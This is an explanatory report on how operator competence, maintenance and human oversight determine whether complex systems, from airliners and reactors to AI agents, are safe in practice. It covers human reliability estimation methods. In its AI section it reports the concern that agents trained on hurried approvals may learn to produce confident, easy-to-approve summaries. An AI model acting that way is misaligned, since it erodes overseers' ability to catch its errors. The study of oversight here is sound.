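# How the safety of advanced systems depends on operator competence and maintenance

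## What operators and upkeep contribute to a system's safety

The safety of a complex technical system depends on its operators and maintenance as well as its design. When engineers argue to a regulator that an airliner is safe, part of their case is that a trained crew will handle certain failures in flight and that mechanics will find others on the ground before they become dangerous. The case therefore relies on predictions about what people will do. Specialists in reliability engineering, accident investigation and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have spent decades studying how well such predictions hold. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, where developers and regulators often respond to concerns about a system's errors by assigning a person to check it.

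*Design safety* is the level of safety a system would reach if people operated and maintained it as its designers assumed. *Achieved safety* is the level it reaches with its actual operators and upkeep.

### Design safety and achieved safety in an airliner

US rules require that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable", which means on the order of one in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault be able to cause it. The manufacturer has to show this by analysis. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in August 2024, allows the analysis to assume that the crew will respond correctly, provided the response needs no exceptional skill or strength, and that reasonable maintenance tasks will be completed correctly. The manufacturer must consider the mistakes that crews and mechanics can be expected to make, and must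 change the design if it requires something they could not do. But the FAA does not currently think it feasible to put a probability on such mistakes. If pilots can recognise the warnings and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may treat the corrective action as done, so the one-in-a-billion figure may be calculated as if the pilots never fail to take it.

Upkeep matters partly because some failures are latent. A backup part can stop working without anyone noticing, because it has nothing to do until something else breaks. The FAA's usual test is that the part's failure rate, multiplied by the time the failure may go unnoticed, should not exceed 1 in 1,000. At that limit, if the second failure, which would now be catastrophic, happens about once in a million flight hours, the combination happens about once in a billion. If an airline then waits ten times the proper interval between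 inspections, the chance of finding the backup dead when it is needed rises to about 1 in 100, and the catastrophe becomes ten times as likely, even though the design hasn't changed. To guard against this, regulators write some inspections into the aircraft's certificate. The Federal Register notice proposing the FAA's current rules calls such a task a certification maintenance requirement.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how far operators' actual performance can differ from what a safety assessment assumes. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down by moving a surface on the tail when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing expected pilots to respond if the software acted when it should not. Boeing assumed they would readily recognise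 the movement and counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column and follow memorised procedures. Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

Boeing had also tested pilots in a simulator, but the test only reproduced the movement of the tail surface. On the real flights, a faulty sensor also set off a stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. In October 2018, a Lion Air crew countered more than twenty nose-down inputs before their aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing all 157 people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Robert Sumwalt,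 chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews had faced.

The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight, with the left sensor again reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. That crew countered several nose-down inputs, then switched off the electric trim and flew on by hand. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The aircraft went back into service with the fault still present. In their final report, summarised by Bellamy (2019), Indonesian investigators blamed a misaligned sensor, gaps in pilot reporting and training, and a breakdown in the oversight of certification.

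The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights, including the one that landed, responded differently from what Boeing had assumed, and it criticized that assumption rather than the crews. Three flights are a small sample, but they are the ones that tested the assumption against the actual fault. To correct such a mismatch, operators can raise training and maintenance to the level the design assumes, or manufacturers can design for the crews and workshops that exist. The board asked for changes to the cockpit, the procedures or the training, wherever each was needed.

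Maintenance engineers make a similar distinction. The FAA's *Reliability Program Methods* (2018) defines an item's *inherent* reliability as the theoretical level set by its design and manufacture, which is the highest anyone can expect of it. *Operational* reliability is the level an airline calculates from its own flying. Going above the inherent level generally takes a redesign. Safety is similar, except that a good operator sometimes rescues a system from a failure its designers never imagined. Achieved safety can therefore rise above design safety, though it usually has more room to fall below it.

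### Operators, competence and upkeep

An *operator* is any person who runs, configures or supervises a system while it is in use, such as a pilot or the engineer who sets up the software the pilot relies on. An *overseer* is an operator whose job is to watch an automated system and step in when it errs, as a pilot does with the autopilot engaged.

*Competence* is the knowledge, practised skill and current familiarity that an operator needs for the task, including in rare failures. Much of the difficulty lies in those rare failures. An aircraft may be certified on the assumption that its pilot will handle a particular failure correctly, but a pilot can fly well for twenty years without meeting that failure, and nothing in that time will have tested the assumption.

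*Upkeep* means inspecting, testing, repairing and updating a system, and supplying the parts, data and services that keep it as designed. This work also requires competent people. Under the FAA's *Air Carrier Maintenance Programs* (2016), an airline must release only airworthy aircraft, provide competent staff and adequate facilities and equipment, and make sure that everyone who works on an aircraft follows the manual. The FAA defines the airline's responsibility broadly and does not let the airline share it, although its rules for private flying do allow sharing.

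### Safety and availability

Good upkeep also keeps machines running, and people easily take that for safety. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines availability as the ability to be in a state to perform as required under given conditions. As a number it is a share of time. NASA's *Availability* gives the formula:

availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

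If an airline needs an aircraft for 1,000 hours and it is fit to fly for 950 of them, the aircraft's availability is 0.95. Availability depends on how often things break and how quickly staff notice a fault, find a replacement part and fit it.

A grounded aircraft has zero availability, but it cannot crash. A workshop that readily grounds aircraft will therefore score badly on availability and lose the airline money, even though it is doing what safety requires. The danger comes from keeping degraded equipment in use. This reasoning applies only to systems that can stop without causing harm, which excludes equipment such as ventilators.

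Sometimes people knowingly keep a system in use with a failed part. A manufacturer may list equipment that can be out of order in flight, with precautions for each item, and the FAA warns that time limits may be necessary where an item affects the odds of a hazardous or catastrophic failure. In other cases nobody knows the part has failed. The FAA uses the term *hidden function* for, among other things, a function that is normally inactive, so that no one can tell whether it is ready until it is needed. Under Electropedia's entry on the up state, an item can work for some functions and not for others at the same time. An aircraft with a dead fire detector can still carry passengers, but it can't warn them of a fire. Safety here depends on the detector's availability, which the airline's punctuality figures do not show.

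Reliability is different from safety. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in software-heavy systems, argued in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson* that accidents increasingly come from unsafe interactions among components that have not failed. MCAS partly fits her description. The sensor gave the wrong angle, but the software responded to it as its specification required.

### The people around an AI system

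Suppose a company gives access to its code and servers to an AI agent, a program that uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks. The employee who approves or refuses the agent's proposed actions is clearly an overseer. The engineer who earlier decided which files and networks the agent could reach, and built the environment for testing it, is also an operator, even if they are not working when the agent runs. Another team does both oversight, by watching the logs, and upkeep, by installing updates. The model itself often comes from an outside supplier, and the company depends on that supplier for updates and continued service, much as an airline depends on its suppliers for parts.

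Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a way to sort these jobs. The paper grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Its authors separate a *task layer*, where the AI system and its users do the work, from an *oversight layer*, where people watch that work and intervene in it. They then divide oversight by what it acts on. Their example is a hospital that uses AI to read scans:

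- In *real-time oversight*, a radiologist corrects an error in the AI's report on one patient.
- In *systemic oversight*, a designer follows the system's results over many cases, looking for *model drift* (a fall in performance as the data or setting departs from what the model was built on), and retrains it if necessary.
- In *compliance oversight*, an officer uses patient reports to require the retraining.

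The company's approver belongs to the first kind and its log-watchers to the second, although they may depend on the supplier for changes to the model itself. The engineer who sets the permissions is harder to classify, because most of that work is done before the system is running. One person can hold several of these roles. The radiologist both uses the tool and oversees it, and in a small firm one engineer may hold every role except the supplier's.

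### What counts as human oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight of an AI system as deliberate human activity "with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when the system is used for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the job to someone and trained them for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an approval step that meets a legal duty but does neither is ineffective.

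Oversight can pass that test in three ways, each more demanding than the last. The first is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. The person must already understand the situation well enough to take control safely, which is harder if, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983, automation erodes the skills needed to take over. The second is *error detection*, in which the overseer notices a bad output and decides whether to override it. This works only if the error is visible, the overseer is able to see it, and the available remedy helps. The third is *synergy*, in which person and machine together do better than either would alone. This requires the overseer to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone.

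A hypothetical case shows why the third is so much harder. An AI system makes 100 decisions, 10 of them wrong. The overseer corrects 4 of the 10, a respectable detection rate, but also overturns 5 correct decisions. That leaves 11 wrong decisions, one more than the system would have made without an overseer.

Overseers need more than competence. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information reaches overseers, whether they notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. They then ask whether overseers are able to act, which takes authority and willingness as well as skill, and whether any useful intervention is available at that moment. A competent employee who sees that an agent is about to delete the wrong database can't prevent it without permission to stop the agent. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, because they make people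 responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

Their framework is a proposal in a preprint, and the evidence for it is modest. They used it to describe oversight in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. That finding is useful, but the exercise did not measure whether the framework reduced harm. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact.

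Every kind of evidence on the size of the gap between design safety and achieved safety, and on what narrows it, has a weakness. Theory explains why people and automation fail together but rarely how often. Reliability calculations give numbers, but these are only as accurate as their assumptions, as the FAA states in its own guidance. Experiments can isolate a cause, though usually in short sessions where participants have little at stake. Fleet records cover years of real work, but operators with good crews also tend to have newer equipment, more money and stricter regulators. Accident investigations examine single events in the most depth and seldom count the flights on which the same lapse did no harm. Records of AI systems in use are the most direct evidence for AI, but they are recent, patchy and often written by the companies whose systems went wrong.

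## Theories of why automated systems still need skilled people

Much of the theory about people who supervise machines goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper on industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more its human operators may matter and the harder their job can become. She reported no experiment of her own. Some steps in her argument follow from what it means to automate a job, while others are claims about human memory and attention that could be wrong.

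### Bainbridge's argument step by step

A designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible, leaving them only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody picked those tasks because people are good at them, so they may be an arbitrary collection.

Operators must usually watch the automatic system, and take over or call someone more experienced when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill. Bainbridge says that when an experienced operator changes a setting, the plant's output moves smoothly to its new level, whereas a novice makes it swing around the target. She argues that physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent a long time watching an automated plant may control it like a novice. She argues that knowledge also depends on use, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves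 by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace.

Operators also need to understand the current state of the process. Bainbridge describes manual operators coming into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before they took over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately has no time to do this.

Operators of an automated plant take over when something is wrong, so the situations they handle are harder than average. They therefore need more skill than someone running the plant by hand on an ordinary day, but if Bainbridge is right that skills fade without practice, they have less.

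She also argues against relying on people to monitor, citing experiments from 1950 as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The system therefore needs alarms. But someone has to notice when the alarms stop working, and operators won't closely watch a system that has worked well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

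Bainbridge then argues that checking the computer's decisions is an impossible task for an operator. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than a person. If designers can specify the decisions fully, a computer will make them faster and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. Operators can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, they have no sound basis for that judgement either. The argument holds only if checking a decision is about as hard as making it, which is often untrue. A person who could not work out a railway timetable can still see that it puts two trains on one platform at the same time.

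Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on operator training, because they so rarely give anyone practice. This follows from the earlier steps if the company still relies on people in an emergency, which Bainbridge did not think it always should. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response where a failure unfolds within seconds. If engineers could not provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. For slower failures, she suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them simulator practice. No instructor can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

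She was not arguing against automation itself. She cited a study in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do.

### Accidents that better operators cannot prevent

Bainbridge's remedies work only if an operator with enough skill, information and time can rescue the system. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in certain systems even such an operator could not. He developed this view, now called normal accident theory, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the character of the system itself, even if they are rare.

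In the theory, a system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has *tight coupling* if a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time or slack for recovery. In a system with both properties, small failures can combine into a problem that operators do not recognise, and the problem can spread before they understand it.

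Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) traces how the accident happened. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The indicator in the control room showed only what signal the valve had received, so it read "closed". No instrument directly measured the water level in the core. Pressure was falling in the core but rising in the pressurizer, a connected vessel. The operators feared the pressurizer would fill completely and be seriously damaged, so they cut back the emergency water supply, which made the loss of cooling worse. The steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in other firms' designs.

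The President's Commission on the Three Mile Island accident named the operators' actions as the major cause. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, instead blamed the equipment, the presentation of information, the emergency procedures and the training. Perrow argued that the operators had to decide how much cooling water to inject before anyone could know which kind of accident they were in. The reactor's maker then issued new instructions, which proved dangerous when another plant followed them some months later.

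Perrow thought training could not close this gap, because it covered the accidents that designers had anticipated, usually with one main cause, while failures can combine in nearly limitless ways. He estimated that the plant had one or two thousand valves. With just 1,000 valves, 499,500 different pairs could be in the wrong position together. Most pairs would do no harm, but nobody can rehearse them all. Training in standard failures may even make matters worse by encouraging operators to mistake strange signals for familiar ones.

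Maintenance is also prone to human error. After a routine test at Three Mile Island, someone left two valves closed that should have been open. Perrow doubted that more education would prevent such slips, and he noted that frequent testing and maintenance put valves in abnormal positions.

However, Three Mile Island is an awkward example of an unforeseeable accident. An engineer at another utility had described how such an accident could unfold in a report that reached the NRC in November 1977. Two months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same valve failure and cut back the water in the same way, and an engineer from the reactor's maker had written a memo warning about it. Perrow replied that utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and that only hindsight shows which of them mattered.

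Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complex interactions and tight coupling raise risk, but they call Perrow too pessimistic because he treats redundancy (backup parts and extra safeguards) as the only engineering remedy. They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core. But designers can also remove a hazard, separate the parts or simplify the system. They can limit harm without predicting every cause, as a shipbuilder provides lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink. At Three Mile Island, a light showing the relief valve's true position would have been such a remedy.

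After the Fukushima disaster, Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, agreed that design, training and mindfulness help, but still held that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist because they "cannot be made safe, regardless of human effort".

### Organisations with few accidents

Other researchers studied organisations where dangerous work seemed to go well, which they called high reliability organisations. The best-known examples are US air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began this research at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, and that Karl Weick soon joined them.

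Aircraft carriers complicate the link between safety and the experience of individual operators. Electric utilities and air traffic control stress long training, careful selection and stable teams. Yet Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that the Navy performed very well with young and largely inexperienced crews. Half of a ship's officers left each year, and crews had to rebuild the working environment from scratch about every eighteen months. They credited continual training and redundancy, with people checking one another's work. On this account, an organisation can have competence that most of its members lack individually, as long as it keeps teaching them.

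The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of a 1999 paper by Weick and his colleagues, presents reliability as something people have to keep achieving through "collective mindfulness". One of the habits involved is deference to expertise, which means that when something goes wrong, whoever knows most about it makes the decision, whatever their rank. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on this work, also identifies learning from near misses and paying attention to small signs of trouble, such as pumps that keep failing in a refinery. An inspector could look for these habits before a serious accident, which makes the theory more useful to a regulator than one that explains accidents only afterwards.

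The evidence is weaker than the carriers' reputation suggests. The researchers chose organisations that were already succeeding, so they could not show that failing ones lacked the same habits. Dulac and colleagues add that the cases do not contradict Perrow, because these systems are loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct mistakes. In peacetime, a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. Safety is also close to being the main purpose of these organisations, whereas most companies have to sell products. If this criticism is right, the research shows what good crews achieve when the design gives them time to recover, but not what they could do at a plant like Three Mile Island.

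Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory because the armed forces had discipline, money, many backups and strong reasons to avoid an accident. He still found a long series of near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

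Sagan also found that redundancy could create danger. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was there partly as a backup, so that its crew could report whether the station had been attacked. If a weapon had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack on the station. Sagan concluded that the history supported Perrow more strongly than it supported the reliability researchers.

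La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had misrepresented his group's position. He and his colleagues had described how certain organisations work, he said, and had never claimed that good organisation guarantees safety. This defence is fair, but it also makes their position harder to refute. The near misses can support either view. At Volk Field, a wiring fault defeated a trusted safeguard, as Perrow would expect, and then an alert officer improvised a remedy, as the Berkeley group would expect. Neither side could say how often someone would intervene in time.

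### Hidden weaknesses and gradual drift

Both theories concentrate on the people present when things go wrong, but the fault in that alarm's wiring was there long before the guard fired. The psychologist James Reason called such a fault a *latent condition*, meaning a weakness left by design, management or maintenance that does harm only when something else goes wrong. He contrasted it with an *active failure*, an error by someone at the controls that has an immediate effect. He compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. The airliner's backup part that has failed without anyone noticing is a latent condition, and so were the closed valves at Three Mile Island.

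Reason's idea leads investigators to examine managers and mechanics as well as pilots. Its weakness is that almost any organisation contains faults that look damning after an accident. Perrow gives the example of a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia, which federal inspectors approved shortly after the company's plant in Bhopal, India, had leaked gas and killed thousands. Nine months later a leak at the West Virginia plant put about 135 people in hospital, and the inspectors returned and found "an accident waiting to happen".

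In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), Reason observed that safety cultures evolve gradually with local conditions, past events, leadership and the mood of the workforce, and asked how this adaptation goes wrong. Jens Rasmussen had offered a mechanism in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured daily work as moving within three limits. Past one limit the organisation loses too much money, past another the staff have too much work, and past the third there are accidents. Managers push work away from the financial limit, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Unless something counters them, both pressures move practice towards the limit of safe operation. Because a system has several layers of defence, people can weaken one without seeing any effect.

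Maintenance is especially prone to gradual cuts that reduce safety without visible harm. Suppose a plant tests a backup pump every month and always finds it working. To save money, a manager changes the test to every two months, and later to every four. Each change roughly doubles the chance that the pump will already be broken when it is needed. But the savings are immediate, and in most years nobody needs the pump, so everyone involved can still point to a good record.

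NASA's space shuttle programme is a real example of similar pressure. Dulac and colleagues quote an account in which a faster launch schedule, meant to secure funding, left less time for required maintenance and testing, while fears about the budget gradually weakened vital procedures. Before the Columbia accident of 2003, shuttle employees received screensavers counting down to a space station launch. This fits Rasmussen's theory, but the theory can easily explain an accident afterwards. To test it, someone would have to record test intervals, repair backlogs and waivers before anything went wrong.

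### Extending Bainbridge to AI

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Mica Endsley (2023), who studies how people keep track of complex situations, argues that AI brings back all the problems Bainbridge described forty years earlier and adds more. She begins with what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation people add, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over. She cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. The count shows that the problem exists, but it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented.

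Her first irony, that AI is still not very intelligent, rests partly on ChatGPT as it was in early 2023 and has dated quickly. The other four depend less on AI being weak:

- As a system becomes more adaptive, people find it harder to form an accurate idea of how it works, and a later update may make that idea wrong.
- People can compensate for an unreliable system by paying more attention, but they are poor judges of when their own awareness is low. In one survey of Tesla drivers, 46% said the autopilot improved their awareness and 45% said it made them more complacent.
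- Biases from training data stay hidden, and an AI recommendation can influence the person who is supposed to correct it.
- Fluent language removes cues, such as sources and signs of doubt, that people use to judge whether information is reliable.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to pursue a goal while approving actions, following a long plan and reading material that the agent produces faster than anyone can review it. People respond by approving requests without much attention. If developers then count those approvals as a sign of good work and train the agent on them, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, a feedback loop that did not exist in the plants Bainbridge described.

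Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they unfold. Others trust better explanations and logs, but these can be wrong, and a tired overseer may not read them. Still others expect better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, which the paper says relies on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated. These objections are not decisive, but the central claim needs stronger evidence. The paper relies partly on developers' own accounts of boredom and on a study of brain activity during essay writing. Neither measures whether people catch fewer of an agent's errors after months of supervising it.

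*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly notes that researchers know less about how the quality of oversight changes during continued use, when a person keeps prompting and approving and nothing signals that closer scrutiny is needed. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) treats the problem Bainbridge described as just one structural cause of failed oversight, separate from *automation bias* (the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence) and from official oversight policies that work as rubber stamps. The distinction matters because restoring an employee's skill will not help if the employer expects every request to be approved. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) proposes a further irony, that an AI model given a specific task may omit an unexpected hazard it would otherwise have reported, and a person who trusts the model is poorly placed to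 notice the omission.

### Where the comparison with process plants fails

Temperatures and pressures in a chemical plant have known safe ranges, so an alarm can sound when one goes out of range. A legal summary or a piece of software often has no such range. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but an AI system's bad output can look just like its good output, especially to someone who could not have done the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent style or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Even experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose their skills, but some AI users may never acquire such skills.

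Scale is another difference. Her operators supervised one process from one control room, whereas a company can run many agents at once, each changing files or sending messages in a different place. A single overseer cannot keep track of what they are all doing. If the agents use the same model, they may also repeat the same mistake in many places before anyone notices it.

AI is in some ways easier to oversee than an airliner. An agent can often be paused, unlike an airliner in flight, and a draft can wait until someone has time to read it. Bainbridge concluded that people are impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Her argument about attention concerns rare failures, whereas an AI system that makes frequent, visible mistakes gives its overseer regular practice. The danger she described should therefore grow as those mistakes become rarer. Her theory applies best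 to fast, reliable agents whose actions are hard to undo, and less well to a tool that drafts text for an expert.

### Predictions that data could test

The theories differ on how much training can achieve. If Perrow is right, better-trained crews on the same complex, tightly coupled equipment will have fewer single-cause accidents, but about as many in which several failures interact. If the Berkeley researchers' findings carry over to such equipment, better-trained crews will have fewer of both. To test this, investigators would have to classify accidents without knowing which crews were better trained. They would also need to define the categories beforehand, as Perrow's own forecast shows. He counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in the US nuclear industry before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more in the following five years. No US commercial reactor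 has melted down since, but his forecast is hard to check because it included near accidents, which he did not define.

They also differ on safeguards. The Berkeley group would expect an extra check or backup to reduce accidents, while Perrow and Sagan would expect some of these additions to cause new accidents. Records of accidents that began in a safety device would help decide between the two views.

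Bainbridge and Endsley predict that as automation becomes more reliable, its overseers will stop a smaller share of the errors that remain. Even so, the system could become safer overall. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 harmful errors a year and its overseer stops 80% of them, leaving 200. A better version makes only 100, and the overseer, now out of practice, stops 30%, leaving 70. A fair test has to count the errors as well as the share that people catch. It also has to record how severe the errors are, because 70 rare failures could do more damage than 200 familiar ones.

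Bainbridge also warned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. If she was right, people overseeing a task they have never done should handle failures worse than people who used to do it and have the same formal training. Judging by the carriers, constant practice within a well-run organisation could make up much of the difference. Employers could test this by giving both groups the same planted faults while they still employ people who learned the work without AI.

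## Calculating risk with operators and maintenance included

Bainbridge and Perrow explain why operators fail, but neither gives the chance that a particular crew will fail at a particular task. Nuclear engineers need that number to estimate the risk of a serious accident. They add up the probabilities of all the failure sequences they can identify, and in many of those sequences the last barrier is a crew that has to act in time. They estimate the crew's chance of failure with techniques called human reliability analysis. Reliability engineers have separate formulas for the effect of repairs, spare parts and tests. Using both methods, an analyst can estimate how much less safe a plant becomes when its crews or its upkeep get worse and the design stays the same.

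### Estimating the chance of a human error

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a widely used method whose manual dates from 2005. Under the NRC's step-by-step guidance, the analyst first decides whether a task involves *diagnosis* (working out what is wrong and what to do about it), *action* (carrying out a step), or both. In ordinary conditions, the probability of error is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action.

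The analyst then multiplies these base values by a number for each of eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of controls and displays, fitness for duty, and how the organisation manages work. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, explain that each factor typically has multipliers for normal, degraded and severely degraded conditions. Some also have multipliers below 1 for better-than-normal conditions.

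Suppose a crew has to work out why a tank is losing water and then close a valve. Under normal conditions, the chance of failure is 0.01 for diagnosis plus 0.001 for action, which is 0.011, or about 1 in 90. For poor training, the manual multiplies the diagnosis figure by 10 and the action figure by 3. The chance of failure becomes 0.1 + 0.003 = 0.103, or about 1 in 10. The crew is now about nine times as likely to fail, almost entirely because it is worse at diagnosis. Unusually good training only halves the base values, so on these figures poor training raises the chance of failure much more than excellent training lowers it.

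Several bad conditions together can give an impossible answer. If the poorly trained crew also has barely enough time (a multiplier of 10) and is under high stress (a multiplier of 2), the multipliers combine to 200, and the probability of a wrong diagnosis comes out as 2. When three or more factors are worse than normal, the manual therefore uses a different formula, where N is the base value and M is the product of the multipliers:

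probability = (N × M) / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

In this case it gives 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67.

### Two people checking the same work

If one reviewer misses 10% of errors, a second reviewer who also misses 10% should reduce the total to 1%, but only if the second is no more likely than usual to miss the errors that the first one missed. Two people with the same training, looking at the same screen, will often make the same mistake. THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), an older method from which SPAR-H took most of its multipliers, has a rule for this. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, and each level has a formula for the chance that the second person fails once the first has failed. If p is the second person's usual chance of failure, the results for p = 10% are:

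| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Under high dependence, a second reviewer, however skilled, misses at least half of what the first one missed. A company that adds a checker may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

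The formulas look more exact than they are. Yang and Park point out that THERP's developers assigned values to the five levels without documenting a technical basis, and that the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts still use the original values. Herberger and Boring (2016) observe in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that dependence can also mean an error makes success more likely at the next step. Someone who has just noticed a mistake may take more care.

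### Testing the estimates against real crews

*The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the NRC published in 2014, compared human reliability analysts' estimates with the performance of licensed crews. Fourteen crews from one nuclear plant responded to accident scenarios in a full control-room simulator at Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts estimated the chance that crews would fail at each of fifteen tasks. The researchers who scored the crews did not see these estimates, and those who reviewed the estimates saw the crews' results only after finishing their review.

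The analysts tended to underestimate the difficulty of the hardest tasks. In one scenario, a tube burst in one of the reactor's steam generators, and the radiation readings that would normally help a crew find the damaged generator had also failed. Seven of the fourteen crews did not identify and isolate it. One team of analysts put the chance of failure at 2.5% for a task that every crew failed. The team had assumed that a crew following the right written procedure no longer had to diagnose anything. In the recordings, crews still had to interpret what they saw, and some became so absorbed in the procedure that they did not question abnormal readings.

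The analysts' estimates also differed from one another, by a factor of up to about 100 in the burst-tube scenarios and about 10 in the others, even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest estimate for each task. Two teams used SPAR-H. One of them classed most tasks as pure action, which the manual's wording allowed, so it started from an error rate ten times lower than the one for diagnosis. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so regulators cannot rely on any of the methods to give a cautious estimate.

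Another scenario tested the THERP rule. The reactor's steam generators had lost their water supply, and the crews had to start an emergency form of cooling before the generators boiled dry. In the harder version, faulty readings hid the signal to start, and seven of ten crews missed the deadline. All seven still started the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most analysts had followed THERP in assuming that a crew that had failed once was more likely to fail again. The rule doesn't take into account the new information the crews had by the time they started the cooling.

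The experiment was too small to check low probabilities. When none of fourteen crews fails a task, the NRC calculates that the true chance of failure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 13%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 successes in a row. The study could therefore reveal bad estimates for hard tasks, but it had too few crews to confirm that low estimates for easy tasks were accurate.

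It also showed that crews at the same plant, following the same procedures, responded to the same accident in very different ways. Teamwork, communication and a sense of urgency affected the results. Most methods model a typical crew, so analysts who use them can overlook differences in competence that determine whether a crew succeeds.

The NRC then ran a smaller study at a US plant, with four crews and nine teams of analysts. At least two teams used each method, so that researchers could separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it. This time the analysts visited the plant, interviewed its trainers and watched a crew in the simulator. Their estimates varied less than those in the international study, and most of them fell as the tasks got easier, as they should. The visits may have helped, but many of the analysts also knew the results of the first study, and some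 had taken part in it.

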